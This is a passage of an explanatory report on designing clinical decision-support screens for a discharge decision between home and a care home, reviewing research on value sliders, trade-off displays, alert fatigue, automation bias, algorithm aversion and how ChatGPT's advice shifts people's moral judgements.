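A patient who sets freedom to 70 and safety to 100 probably thinks she has put safety first. But the software multiplies freedom by 1.5, which gives 105, so it will send her home. Once freedom is above 67, no safety setting can change the result. Setting both sliders to 100 has the same effect as setting both to 10, so she can ask for the maximum of everything without learning that she has to give something up.

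*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with 19 such sliders, one for each value in a recent version of Schwartz's theory. A language model scored every post in a person's Twitter/X feed from 0 to 6 on each value. The user set each slider between −1 (show less) and 1 (show more), and the program multiplied each score by its slider's setting and added the results. If the sliders for tradition and independent thought are both at 1, a post that scores 6 on tradition and 0 on independent thought gets the same total as a post with the reverse scores, so the total doesn't reflect the conflict between the two values.

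In an experiment, 250 people adjusted the sliders and then tried to tell their own feed from the platform's usual one, with neither labelled. They succeeded in 72.6% of trials if they had moved one slider and 61.5% if they had moved more, compared with 50% for guessing. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues write that the design "masked" some conflicts because users could adjust each value independently, but they did not measure whether users noticed the conflicts. The lower success rate is only indirect evidence that users missed them, since mixing values may also make a feed less distinctive.

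The doctor and patient should see the options and forecasts before anyone asks them to set weights with the sliders. In FairAware, people used sliders to weight four measures of fairness. Of the 70 participants, 14 named the page with the sliders as the most helpful. Another 11 named it as the least helpful, generally because they had to set weights before they understood the measures.

The screen could also avoid weights. After the doctor has described the care home, the screen could ask the patient, "How many people in 100 would have to fall before you would choose the care home?" If she answers 40, a risk of 30 in 100 is acceptable to her. If she answers "somewhere between 20 and 45", the present risk of 30 is within that range, and the screen should leave the choice open.

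### Showing the trade-off itself

Instead of separate sliders, a screen can offer options that each state both drawbacks. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) used this design in a survey of 777 people in the United States. In one example, participants chose among four hiring programs. One strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct, and another favoured nobody but was often badly wrong about an applicant's chances. The other two fell in between, with some of each fault, and participants could not choose a program without faults.

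Participants preferred different trade-offs for health insurance, hiring, prison sentences and mortgages, so a hospital should be wary of reusing a patient's weights from one decision in another. Bosri and colleagues also dropped a "no preference" answer after a pilot, to encourage people to choose. That suits a survey, but a patient for whom the flat and the care home are on a par needs a way to say so.

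A chart can do the same for more options. It could plot freedom along the bottom and safety up the side, with a dot for each option. The flat would be low on the right and the care home high on the left. The flat with a daily carer might lie well above the flat alone and only slightly to its left, which would show at once that the choice is less stark than it seemed. But freedom has no natural unit, so a designer can make the care home look like a greater sacrifice by stretching the bottom axis.

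The experiments on adjustable displays offer useful methods but little proof that the displays work. *FairVizARD* (2025) had 18 people compare two ride-sharing algorithms, using both an interactive display and a dashboard of numbers. The researchers expected each person to rank the algorithms the same way in both. A hospital could use the same check. If doctors rank the flat and the care home differently when only the display changes, the display is affecting their ranking. With 18 people, the study can help generate design ideas but can't reliably measure a small effect. *I think this is fair* (2025) had users rank their priorities for fairness, explore the trade-offs and then rank them again. A changed ranking would show that exploring had an effect, but the user might have changed it out of confusion.

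*Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of cards for product designers. The first version had a seven-point slider for rating each value. The second version replaced the sliders with a map on which designers place conflicting values next to each other. Interviews with the 12 designers who tried the second version were encouraging, but the designers were planning products and reporting their own impressions, so doctors might react differently.

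Trade-off displays are still rare in software that people can buy or download. *Designing for Ethical AI* (Narayanan, 2025) reviewed eight AutoML tools, which build machine-learning models with little expert help, for how well they support fairness in hiring. The thesis counts 173 features as present (27%), 211 as partial (33%) and 256 as missing (40%). (The thesis prints slightly different percentages, which do not match its counts.) Very few tools helped users compare results between groups or see how much a gain in fairness would reduce performance.

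The tools varied widely around the average. DataRobot had 85% of the features and Dataiku 70%, while the four tools that users operate by writing code averaged about 5%. Those four have no graphical screen of their own, so their lack of visual displays is expected. Narayanan walked through the tools as a non-expert might, but did not test them with users. The review therefore shows what the tools offer, but even a tool with every feature might confuse an HR manager.

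### When most alarms are false

A clear screen is no use if doctors have stopped reading it. Suppose a hospital makes 1,000 discharge decisions, of which 50 contain a real value conflict. Its detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the others:

- Real conflicts flagged: 0.90 × 50 = 45
- False alarms: 0.10 × 950 = 95
- Share of alarms that are right: 45 / (45 + 95) = 32%

Two in three alarms are false, even though the detector sounds accurate, because decisions without a conflict are so much more common. Catching every conflict would barely help, since only 50 of 145 alarms (34%) would be right. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 2% would leave 19 false alarms, and 45 of 64 alarms (70%) would be right. But a stricter detector usually misses more conflicts. If it caught only 35 of the 50, the other 15 patients would get no flag, and someone has to decide whether fewer interruptions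 justify missing them.

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to alerts after seeing too many. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two possible causes: overload, from too much work and too many uninformative alerts, and desensitisation, from seeing the same alert repeatedly. A flag reading "freedom against safety" could cause both if it appeared for every patient over 80. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that clinicians can get into the habit of dismissing false alarms and then dismiss true ones too.

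Evidence on how often clinicians override alerts comes mostly from prescription warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found average override rates from 46% to 96%. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) report in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* that doctors at one Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction warnings in 2020.

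High override rates don't prove that doctors ignored the warnings. At the Saudi hospital, the two most common reasons doctors gave for overriding an alert were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%), so many of them said they would follow the alert's advice. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers judged 68% of 496 overrides appropriate, although the sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* also warns against treating an override as a sign of fatigue or unsafe care, since the alert may have been a duplicate or the patient may have been a known exception.

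Override rates also depend on whether an alert tells clinicians something new. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that clinicians overrode only 37% of warnings that a patient's genes might make certain painkillers risky. The rate was 60% for patients who already had such a painkiller on record and, judging from the figures, only about 4% for the rest. A flag about the discharge patient might similarly get more attention if it appeared only when a nurse first recorded her wish to go home than if it reappeared every morning.

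The timing of a prompt also matters. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a clinician described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and dismissing a prompt to update the resuscitation decision. That decision depends heavily on values, but the prompt came at the wrong moment. The flag about going home should appear when the doctor starts the discharge plan.

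Drug alerts may be a poor guide to value conflicts in other respects. A pharmacist can check whether overriding a drug alert was appropriate, but sensible people may disagree about whether a value conflict was worth flagging. A doctor may also dismiss the flag because she has already discussed the conflict with the patient. Hospitals should therefore record whether anyone asked the patient about the conflict, as well as how often doctors override the flags.

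### A better discharge screen

Here is a poor version of the invented hospital's screen:

> HIGH FALL RISK: 30%. Patient declines placement.
> Recommended: care home (confidence 85%).
> Accept (preselected) / Override and give reason

A better version might read:

> Where should this patient live after she leaves hospital?
> Forecast: of 100 patients like her, about 30 have a serious fall within six months at home (range 24 to 36) and about 12 in a care home. There is no forecast for home with a daily carer.
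> Her words: "I want to go back to my own kitchen." (Nurse's note, Tuesday)
> To discuss with her: is living at home worth the extra risk?
> Not considered: her neighbours, her daughter's worries. Add anything else that matters.
> Home / Home with a daily carer / Care home / Not decided yet, review tomorrow

| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| A question replaces "HIGH FALL RISK" | The old heading gave only one side of the conflict |
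| Counts for both places replace a single percentage | The doctor can compare the options and see that the care home has risks too |
| A range replaces "confidence 85%" | The doctor can see that the uncertainty is about falls, not about what the patient wants |
| Her own words replace "declines placement" | The old phrase described her wish as a refusal |
| A question for her replaces the recommendation | This separates the forecast from the value judgement |
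| A list of missing values, with room for more | The doctor is more likely to notice what the software left out |
| A third option | A carer might remove much of the conflict |
| Named options replace "accept" and "override" | Going home no longer looks like an exception that needs an excuse |
| Nothing preselected, and a review date | Doing nothing no longer selects the care home, and the decision cannot drift |

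The new screen takes longer to read. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) compared a short card about an AI system with a long report. Some people valued the card because they could grasp it quickly, while others found it too simple for complex decisions. The hospital could keep the screen to these few lines and put the details of the forecast behind a link that stays available.

Before adopting the screen, the hospital could randomly assign doctors to one of its two versions and show them all the same invented patients. It could then ask the doctors to restate both sides of the conflict, say what would change the answer, name a missing value and separate the forecast from the value judgement. The hospital shouldn't count a rise in the number of patients sent home as success, because some of them may have been better off in the care home.

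Verheyden and colleagues recommend building short checks of understanding into the software. These can help, but they take time. In the study of parents, two-thirds of those who failed the quiz and tried again improved their score, but 44% of those given the most demanding version called the process a burden, compared with 17% of those who saw plain text. A doctor with eight patients to discharge would soon click through a quiz on each of them, so the hospital might do better to use the checks in training and on an occasional real case.

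## Automation bias and how it is measured

A doctor who can restate both sides of a conflict may still do whatever the software recommends. Following the software is often sensible, since it may be right more often than the user. Automation bias is relying on it more than its record justifies, or continuing to follow it despite having good evidence that it is wrong about the case at hand.

### Why people defer to software

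One cause of automation bias is that accepting the software's output saves effort. Suppose the hospital's forecast of patient falls is badly wrong for one patient in 20, and a doctor needs five minutes to check a forecast against the patient's notes. Finding one error then takes 100 minutes on average. If the software improves to one bad error in 100 forecasts, finding one takes 500 minutes. Each remaining error does as much harm as before, but a busy doctor has less reason to expect the next check to find one.

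People also defer because they believe the machine is better than they are, and this belief can make them careless even when it is correct. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which recruiters with high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) describe "customisation bias", in which people who have adjusted a system may trust its output too much because they think it reflects their own knowledge. A doctor who has just set the sliders for freedom and safety could be especially prone to this bias.

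The third cause is loss of practice and attention. The cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial operators. When engineers automate most of a job, the operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Watching is tiring, and the operator no longer practises the skills needed to take over. Operators therefore need more training than before, even though their work seems easier. Similarly, a doctor who has approved 50 routine discharge plans in a row may be too tired or out of practice to catch an error in the 51st.

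### Wrong advice and missing flags

Suppose two departments recorded the 84-year-old patient's fall and the software counted it twice. Her true risk of a serious fall at home is 20%, not 30%, so going home adds 8 percentage points of risk instead of 18. If she considers a serious fall six times as bad as six months at home is good, the expected harm of going home is 0.08 × 6 = 0.48 times the benefit, so her values favour going home. With the wrong forecast, the ratio is 0.18 × 6 = 1.08, which favours the care home. A doctor who accepts the 30% without opening the notes makes a commission error and sends her to the care home against her own values.

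A doctor makes an omission error by assuming that no flag means no conflict and arranging the care home without asking the patient what she wants.

Omission errors can cancel the benefit of a conflict detector. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 discharge decisions contained a real value conflict, and a strict detector caught 35 of them. Suppose doctors without software would notice 40. If they keep looking just as carefully when they have the detector, they should notice about 80% of the 15 conflicts it misses, or 12, for a total of 47. If they stop looking, they find only 35, five fewer than without it. A detector that catches 45 would leave them better off even if they stopped looking, though five patients would still get no discussion.

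The experiments described below all measured commission errors, which are easier to study because researchers can show people wrong advice and count how many accept it. Measuring omission errors requires giving two groups of doctors the same cases, one with software that stays silent and one with no software, and comparing how many problems each group notices. This gap in the evidence matters for value conflicts because a system that flags them can lead users to overlook the ones it misses.

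### Counting overturned judgements

One measure of automation bias is the share of consultations in which wrong advice overturns a correct first judgement. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues used this measure in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then two weeks later saw the same images with an AI's estimate beside them. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, because 25% is the minimum that one kind of DNA test requires.

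The 28 experts made 560 estimates with AI help. In 38 of them, an expert who had been right alone ended up wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate:

38 / 560 = 6.8%, or about 7%

In another 29 cases, correct advice turned a wrong answer into a right one. The AI therefore moved slightly more answers to the wrong side of the 25% line than to the correct side. But it also made the estimates more accurate on average, reducing the average error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown. Whether the advice helps depends on whether the hospital needs a good estimate or a correct yes or no.

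The 7% is the share of all 560 estimates in which an expert gave up a correct judgement for wrong advice. It understates the chance that an expert will give in to wrong advice, because this error was impossible in the many estimates where the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. If, for example, only 140 estimates combined a correct first judgement with wrong advice, the rate among those would be 38/140, or 27%.

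The 38 may also include changes that the AI did not cause. People who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, rarely give exactly the same answer, and some answers will cross the line by chance. A control group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how often this happens.

The choice of denominator also affects the results of *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public. The public sample came from nine countries and included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university. Each participant judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually saw a recommendation, attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

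In the easier rounds, participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer suggested by the AI in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. Both figures include rounds in which the advice was right. In rounds with wrong advice, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. These estimates are roughly double the first figures, although they describe the same behavior.

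Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including training with AI, may explain the cadets' lower rate. But the cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right. The public got 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The statistical adjustment should remove some of this difference, but people who can barely do a task have good reason to take advice. The public also answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was far more familiar. The comparison shows that susceptibility differs between groups, but it doesn't show that a course on AI would reduce it.

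### Weight of advice

Counting overturned judgements works for yes-or-no questions. For estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice, which measures how far someone moves from a first answer towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose the doctor first estimates the patient's risk of a serious fall at 10%, sees the software's estimate of 30%, and then revises the estimate to 20%. The weight of advice is (20 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 0.5. It would be 0 if the doctor had stayed at 10% and 1 if the doctor had adopted the software's 30%.

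People can give advice a high weight without being biased. If the doctor and the software are about equally accurate and make independent errors, the average of their estimates will usually be better than either, so a weight near 0.5 is sensible. Rosbach and colleagues report that people typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice, but that family doctors who used AI to assess cancer risk moved 54%. To show bias, a researcher must compare the weights people give to good and bad advice. The pathology experts moved towards AI estimates even when these were worse than their own, though they moved less.

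The formula also behaves badly when the first answer is close to the advice. A doctor who starts at 28%, sees 30% and ends at 32% has a weight of 2, although all three numbers are nearly the same. If the first answer equals the advice, the formula divides by zero. Rosbach and colleagues therefore used a version that always lies between 0 and 1:

distance moved / (distance moved + distance still left to the advice)

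This version doesn't show whether the doctor moved towards the advice or away from it. If the doctor starts at 20%, sees 30% and drops to 15%, the original formula gives −0.5, and the negative sign shows a move away from the advice. The second version gives 5 / (5 + 15) = 0.25, the same as for a doctor who moved a quarter of the way towards it.

On this second measure, the experts averaged 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. There were 19 overturned judgements in each condition, but the wrong answers were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19 points without it. With so few cases this is only suggestive, but it is relevant to hospital wards, which are rarely free of time pressure.

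### When "I don't know" disappears

Both measures assume that people answer before and after the advice, so they miss those who would have declined to answer without it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments on this with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline. Some could consult an AI. The researchers chose questions that this AI nearly always got wrong, so that following it would not help.

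The table gives the share of questions participants declined to answer. In experiments 2 to 4, some participants also gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining.

| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI on request | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b: recorded AI answers on request | 44% | 3% | | |
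| 2: participants also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: a reminder of the money at every question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answer shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

When no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with AI got 9.2%. The advice therefore replaced correct answers that people would have given by themselves. In the second experiment, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

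Money made people more careful in the third experiment. They asked the AI about 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they got more answers right. But they still declined far less often than people without AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation cannot explain the result, because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Someone who has found AI reliable on other subjects may reasonably expect it to be reliable about films too. The experiments show that an available answer can make people unwilling to say "I don't know", but not that everyone who accepted the answer was irrational. The researchers did not test whether the same happens when the advice is usually right.

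The fourth experiment is most like the discharge screen, where a recommendation would appear without anyone asking for it. If the film results carry over, a recommendation there would make doctors less likely to choose "Not decided yet".

### When disagreeing takes more work

In the poor version of the screen, a doctor could accept the care home with one click but had to give a reason for overriding it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar imbalance. The researchers asked 2,784 people to check ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions, which an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted the errors. Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right one.

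Participants who had to enter the right figure rejected fewer of the AI's figures, both wrong and correct, so their overall accuracy did not fall. It was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors. The extra work made people more reluctant to disagree with the AI, whether or not it was right. In a hospital the two kinds of mistake may not be equally serious, since wrongly accepting a move to a care home could mean that a patient loses her home, while wrongly questioning one might waste an hour.

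Other attempts to change people's behaviour failed. Participants did equally well whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, which counts against the idea that first impressions of a system determine later trust. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference either, perhaps because it was only £0.75.

Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. A doctor may likewise notice a wrong age on the discharge screen but miss that the software bases its "safe" label only on falls.

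About 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week or more before. Those with favourable views accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall, though sceptics rejected more correct figures. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. These findings are correlational, so they don't show that making people more sceptical would make them more accurate.

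### Doctors who could have learned better

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians discover a program's errors through repeated use. They ran two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

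The classification was worthless because the drug worked equally well in both groups. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

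| Experiment and AI label | Patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1, less sensitive | 56% | 51 | 50 |
| 2, highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2, less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians' treatment choices helped hide the error. In the second experiment, they treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, of whom about 16 recovered, and about 11 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients, of whom about 8 recovered. Anyone who counted recoveries after treatment would think the drug worked better in the first group. To see that the drug was useless, the physicians had to compare treated with untreated patients, but they had left only about seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

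The same could happen with discharges. If doctors send nearly every patient with a high forecast to a care home, they will rarely see how such patients would have managed at home. A forecast that is far too high could then go uncorrected for years, and each patient who does well in the care home would seem to confirm it.

These experiments do not show that physicians trust an AI more than a colleague, because no group saw patients without labels or with labels from a human expert. In an earlier study by the same researchers, internet users also followed a wrong classification that was not attributed to AI, so the label itself may matter more than its source. The physicians also knew nothing else about the patients and couldn't draw on experience with the disease. Physicians with favourable views of AI did not follow it more closely, unlike participants with such views in Beck and colleagues'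 study.

### When people reject good advice

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of human judgement, even when the machine is more reliable. It can be as harmful as automation bias. If the 30% forecast is right and the doctor dismisses it, the patient may go home without the grab rails and the carer that would have prevented a fall. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

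The same person can show both tendencies. Beck and colleagues cite 2015 research in which people turned against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it did better than humans overall. A doctor might accept forecasts without question for a year, then start ignoring the software after one patient with a low forecast breaks a hip.

Measuring aversion is difficult because someone who keeps a first answer may be confident in it. Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds. This figure probably overstates aversion. Only about half of the advice was correct, so 45% of all the rounds would be about 90% of those with correct advice. A share that high suggests the count includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

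The pathology experts offer better evidence of caution. They switched from their own first judgement to the AI's side of the 25% line in only 67 of 560 estimates. Reliance also fell with experience, by about 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale for each step up through four levels, or 0.18 between experts with under five years' experience and those with over 15. Rosbach and colleagues point out that relying less on the AI protects experts from bad advice but may also make them fail to use good advice.

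Skin diagnosis shows a similar pattern. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics (DBMI), describes a study of nearly 800 people, from laypeople to family doctors, who used an AI that explained its diagnoses in plain language. Wrong explanations swayed participants with more clinical training far less, but still had some effect on them.

Expertise does not always prevent automation bias. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms correctly about 80% of the time, but only 20% to 45% of the time when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. More experienced radiologists lost less accuracy, but theirs still fell. Ziadeh and Knoche surveyed 37 studies of people making decisions with AI and found conflicting results on whether experts show automation bias, even when the software plays the same role.

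Some of the disagreement may come from differences in how much the experts' knowledge could help them. The pathologists were doing a task they knew well, while the physicians in the drug experiments faced a fictitious disease. In the discharge case, an experienced doctor may notice an implausible forecast because she has seen hundreds of patients after a fall. She can infer much less from that experience about how much this patient values her kitchen, so she may have little besides what the patient tells her to weigh against the software's recommendation on that question.

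### Better than people alone, worse than the best

AI help usually improves people's performance despite automation bias. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, found that people with AI did better than people alone. The average difference was 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). But people with AI did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever was better alone, the human or the AI.

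Two tasks from one of these experiments show how this can happen:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People were poor at spotting fake reviews. They improved with the AI's help, but they overruled it often enough that they did worse than the AI would have alone. They were good at identifying birds, and with the AI they did better than either could alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. Across all the experiments, humans and AI together beat the better of the two by 0.46 when humans were stronger and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

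Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The 0.35 figure comes from only 171 results, because most studies did not test the AI alone. The shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so this is not good evidence that it has grown.

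Explanations made no reliable difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis people gained more from AI that gave explanations. The studies vary widely and the comparison is exploratory, so it is too early to conclude that explanations reduce automation bias. They might make people follow advice more often, which raises average performance whenever the advice is mostly good.

If the software forecasts falls better than the doctor does, a doctor who adjusts its forecasts will probably make them worse on average. The doctor therefore has a fair reason to leave most forecasts alone, unless he or she has information the software lacks, such as that the patient fell off a chair. This argument for removing the doctor does not extend to the choice between the flat and the care home, because the experiments all had a measure of performance, which that choice lacks.

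In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI also did better when each handled different parts of a task. The hospital could divide the work this way, with the software forecasting falls and the doctor and patient deciding what to do about them. But a doctor who sees "Recommended: care home" beside the forecast gets advice on both parts and may follow all of it.

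## How AI advice changes moral judgements

When pathologists accept a wrong AI estimate of the percentage of tumour cells in an image, researchers can count it as an error because they know the true percentage. They can't do this when doctors choose between a flat and a care home for a patient, because sensible people disagree about which is right. If the software recommends the care home and the doctor agrees, the doctor may have been swayed by the recommendation or may have favoured the care home all along. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin point out in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that the usual definitions of relying too much or too little on AI assume that a decision has a known right answer.

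### Letting a coin choose the advice

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the software's recommendation at random. Suppose 200 doctors read the 84-year-old patient's case. For 100 of them, picked at random, the software recommends going home, and for the other 100 it recommends the care home. If 80 doctors in the first group and 50 in the second send her home, the advice has changed the share choosing home by 30 percentage points. Apart from chance, the groups differ only in the advice they saw, so researchers can measure its effect without knowing which choice is right.

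The follow rate gives the same result. In this example, 80 doctors followed the advice to send her home and 50 followed the advice to choose the care home, which makes 130 of 200, or 65%. If the advice had no influence, about 50% would still "follow" it, because a coin agrees with people half the time. With two options and groups of equal size,

effect = follow rate − (100% − follow rate) = 65 − 35 = 30 percentage points

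A follow rate of 86% therefore means that the advice moved choices by 86 − 14 = 72 points.

If no doctor chooses an option just because the software recommended the other one, the 30-point difference is also the share of doctors whose decision depended on the advice. Of every 100 doctors, 50 would send the patient home whatever the software recommended, 20 would choose the care home regardless, and 30 would follow the recommendation. The researchers can't tell which doctors those 30 are, because each doctor sees only one recommendation. They also can't tell whether the advice improved the decisions.

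Researchers can calculate the effect of advice only if the software recommends each option some of the time. If it always recommended the care home and 65% of doctors chose it, they might have chosen it anyway.

### A stranger on a bridge

*Zombies in the loop?* (2022) reported that people trusted AI advisers on ethical decisions even when the advisers were untrustworthy. For *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (2023), the same three researchers, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, asked ChatGPT several times, in different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. Its answers were sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers kept three answers of each kind to use as advice.

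In December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release, researchers recruited 1,851 people in the United States. Each read a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the "switch" version, someone can divert it to a track where it will kill one person. In the "bridge" version, someone can stop it by pushing a large stranger off a bridge. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but not of pushing the stranger. Before giving their own judgement, participants read an answer to the dilemma, which the researchers attributed either to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor".

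In the bridge version, 63% of participants who knew the advice came from ChatGPT approved of pushing the stranger when the advice favoured it, compared with 25% when the advice opposed it. This 38-point effect was enough to reverse the majority view. The advice also changed judgements in the switch version. Krügel and colleagues describe the effect as almost the same whether or not people knew that a chatbot had given the advice, but the bridge results fit this description less well. When the advice was attributed to a "moral advisor", the figures were 72% and 17%, a 55-point effect. The difference between the two effects only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .054).

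The researchers also asked participants whether they would have judged the same way without the advice, and 80% said yes. Many of them really would have, so this figure alone doesn't show that anyone was mistaken. But the researchers used the answers to work out how participants thought they would have judged without advice. If participants had correctly allowed for its influence, these imagined judgements would have been about the same in both groups. Instead, people who had read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to think they would have approved of it without the advice, so they had underestimated its influence on them. Only 67% thought the other participants would have judged the same way without advice, so participants were more likely to suspect that it had influenced others than themselves.

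The 38-point difference may overstate the effect on ordinary users. Krügel and colleagues kept only the 767 participants (41%) who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. This suits a test of whether knowing the source matters, but it excluded people who had skimmed the advice and were presumably less affected by it. Dropping people after they saw the advice also weakens the random assignment. If those who disagreed with the advice were more likely to misremember it, the remaining participants would seem more influenced by it than the full group was.

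### Advice without reasons

The discharge software could recommend the care home with or without giving reasons. If doctors follow it because its reasons are good, removing the reasons should weaken its influence. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) tested this with 1,269 people and the bridge dilemma. It used two of the old ChatGPT answers, one for pushing the stranger and one against, and a second version of each that kept only the advice.

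| Adviser | Reasons given | Approved when advised to push | Approved when advised not to | Effect of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| "Moral advisor" | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| "Moral advisor" | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

The reasons made no detectable difference. ChatGPT's advice had 11 points more influence without them, but the margin of error is roughly 14 points, so this could be chance. Even allowing for that margin, the reasons are unlikely to have added more than a few points.

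Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find moral dilemmas unpleasant and welcome any advice that gets them out of one, so they follow the advice first and find it convincing afterwards. As evidence, they compare participants who followed reasoned advice attributed to ChatGPT with participants who followed the same advice attributed to the "moral advisor". The ChatGPT group gave the advice less moral authority (2.79 against 3.19 on a scale from 0 to 6) but rated it as more plausible (4.31 against 3.79). The researchers think people made up for the chatbot's lack of authority by persuading themselves that its advice was sound.

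A simpler explanation could account for at least part of that gap. People may need to find advice quite plausible before they will take it from an adviser they don't respect. The people who followed ChatGPT's advice would then have been more convinced from the start, without any rationalising. The ratings from all participants, including those who rejected the advice, are consistent with this. The reasoned version scored 3.95 for ChatGPT and 3.76 for the "moral advisor", a much smaller difference.

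People may also have thought of the deleted reasons themselves. Anyone told that it is right to sacrifice one person for five can work out the argument that this saves more people. A doctor who sees only "Recommended: care home" has less information about the reason, although most doctors would guess that it involves falls.

### When reasons did matter

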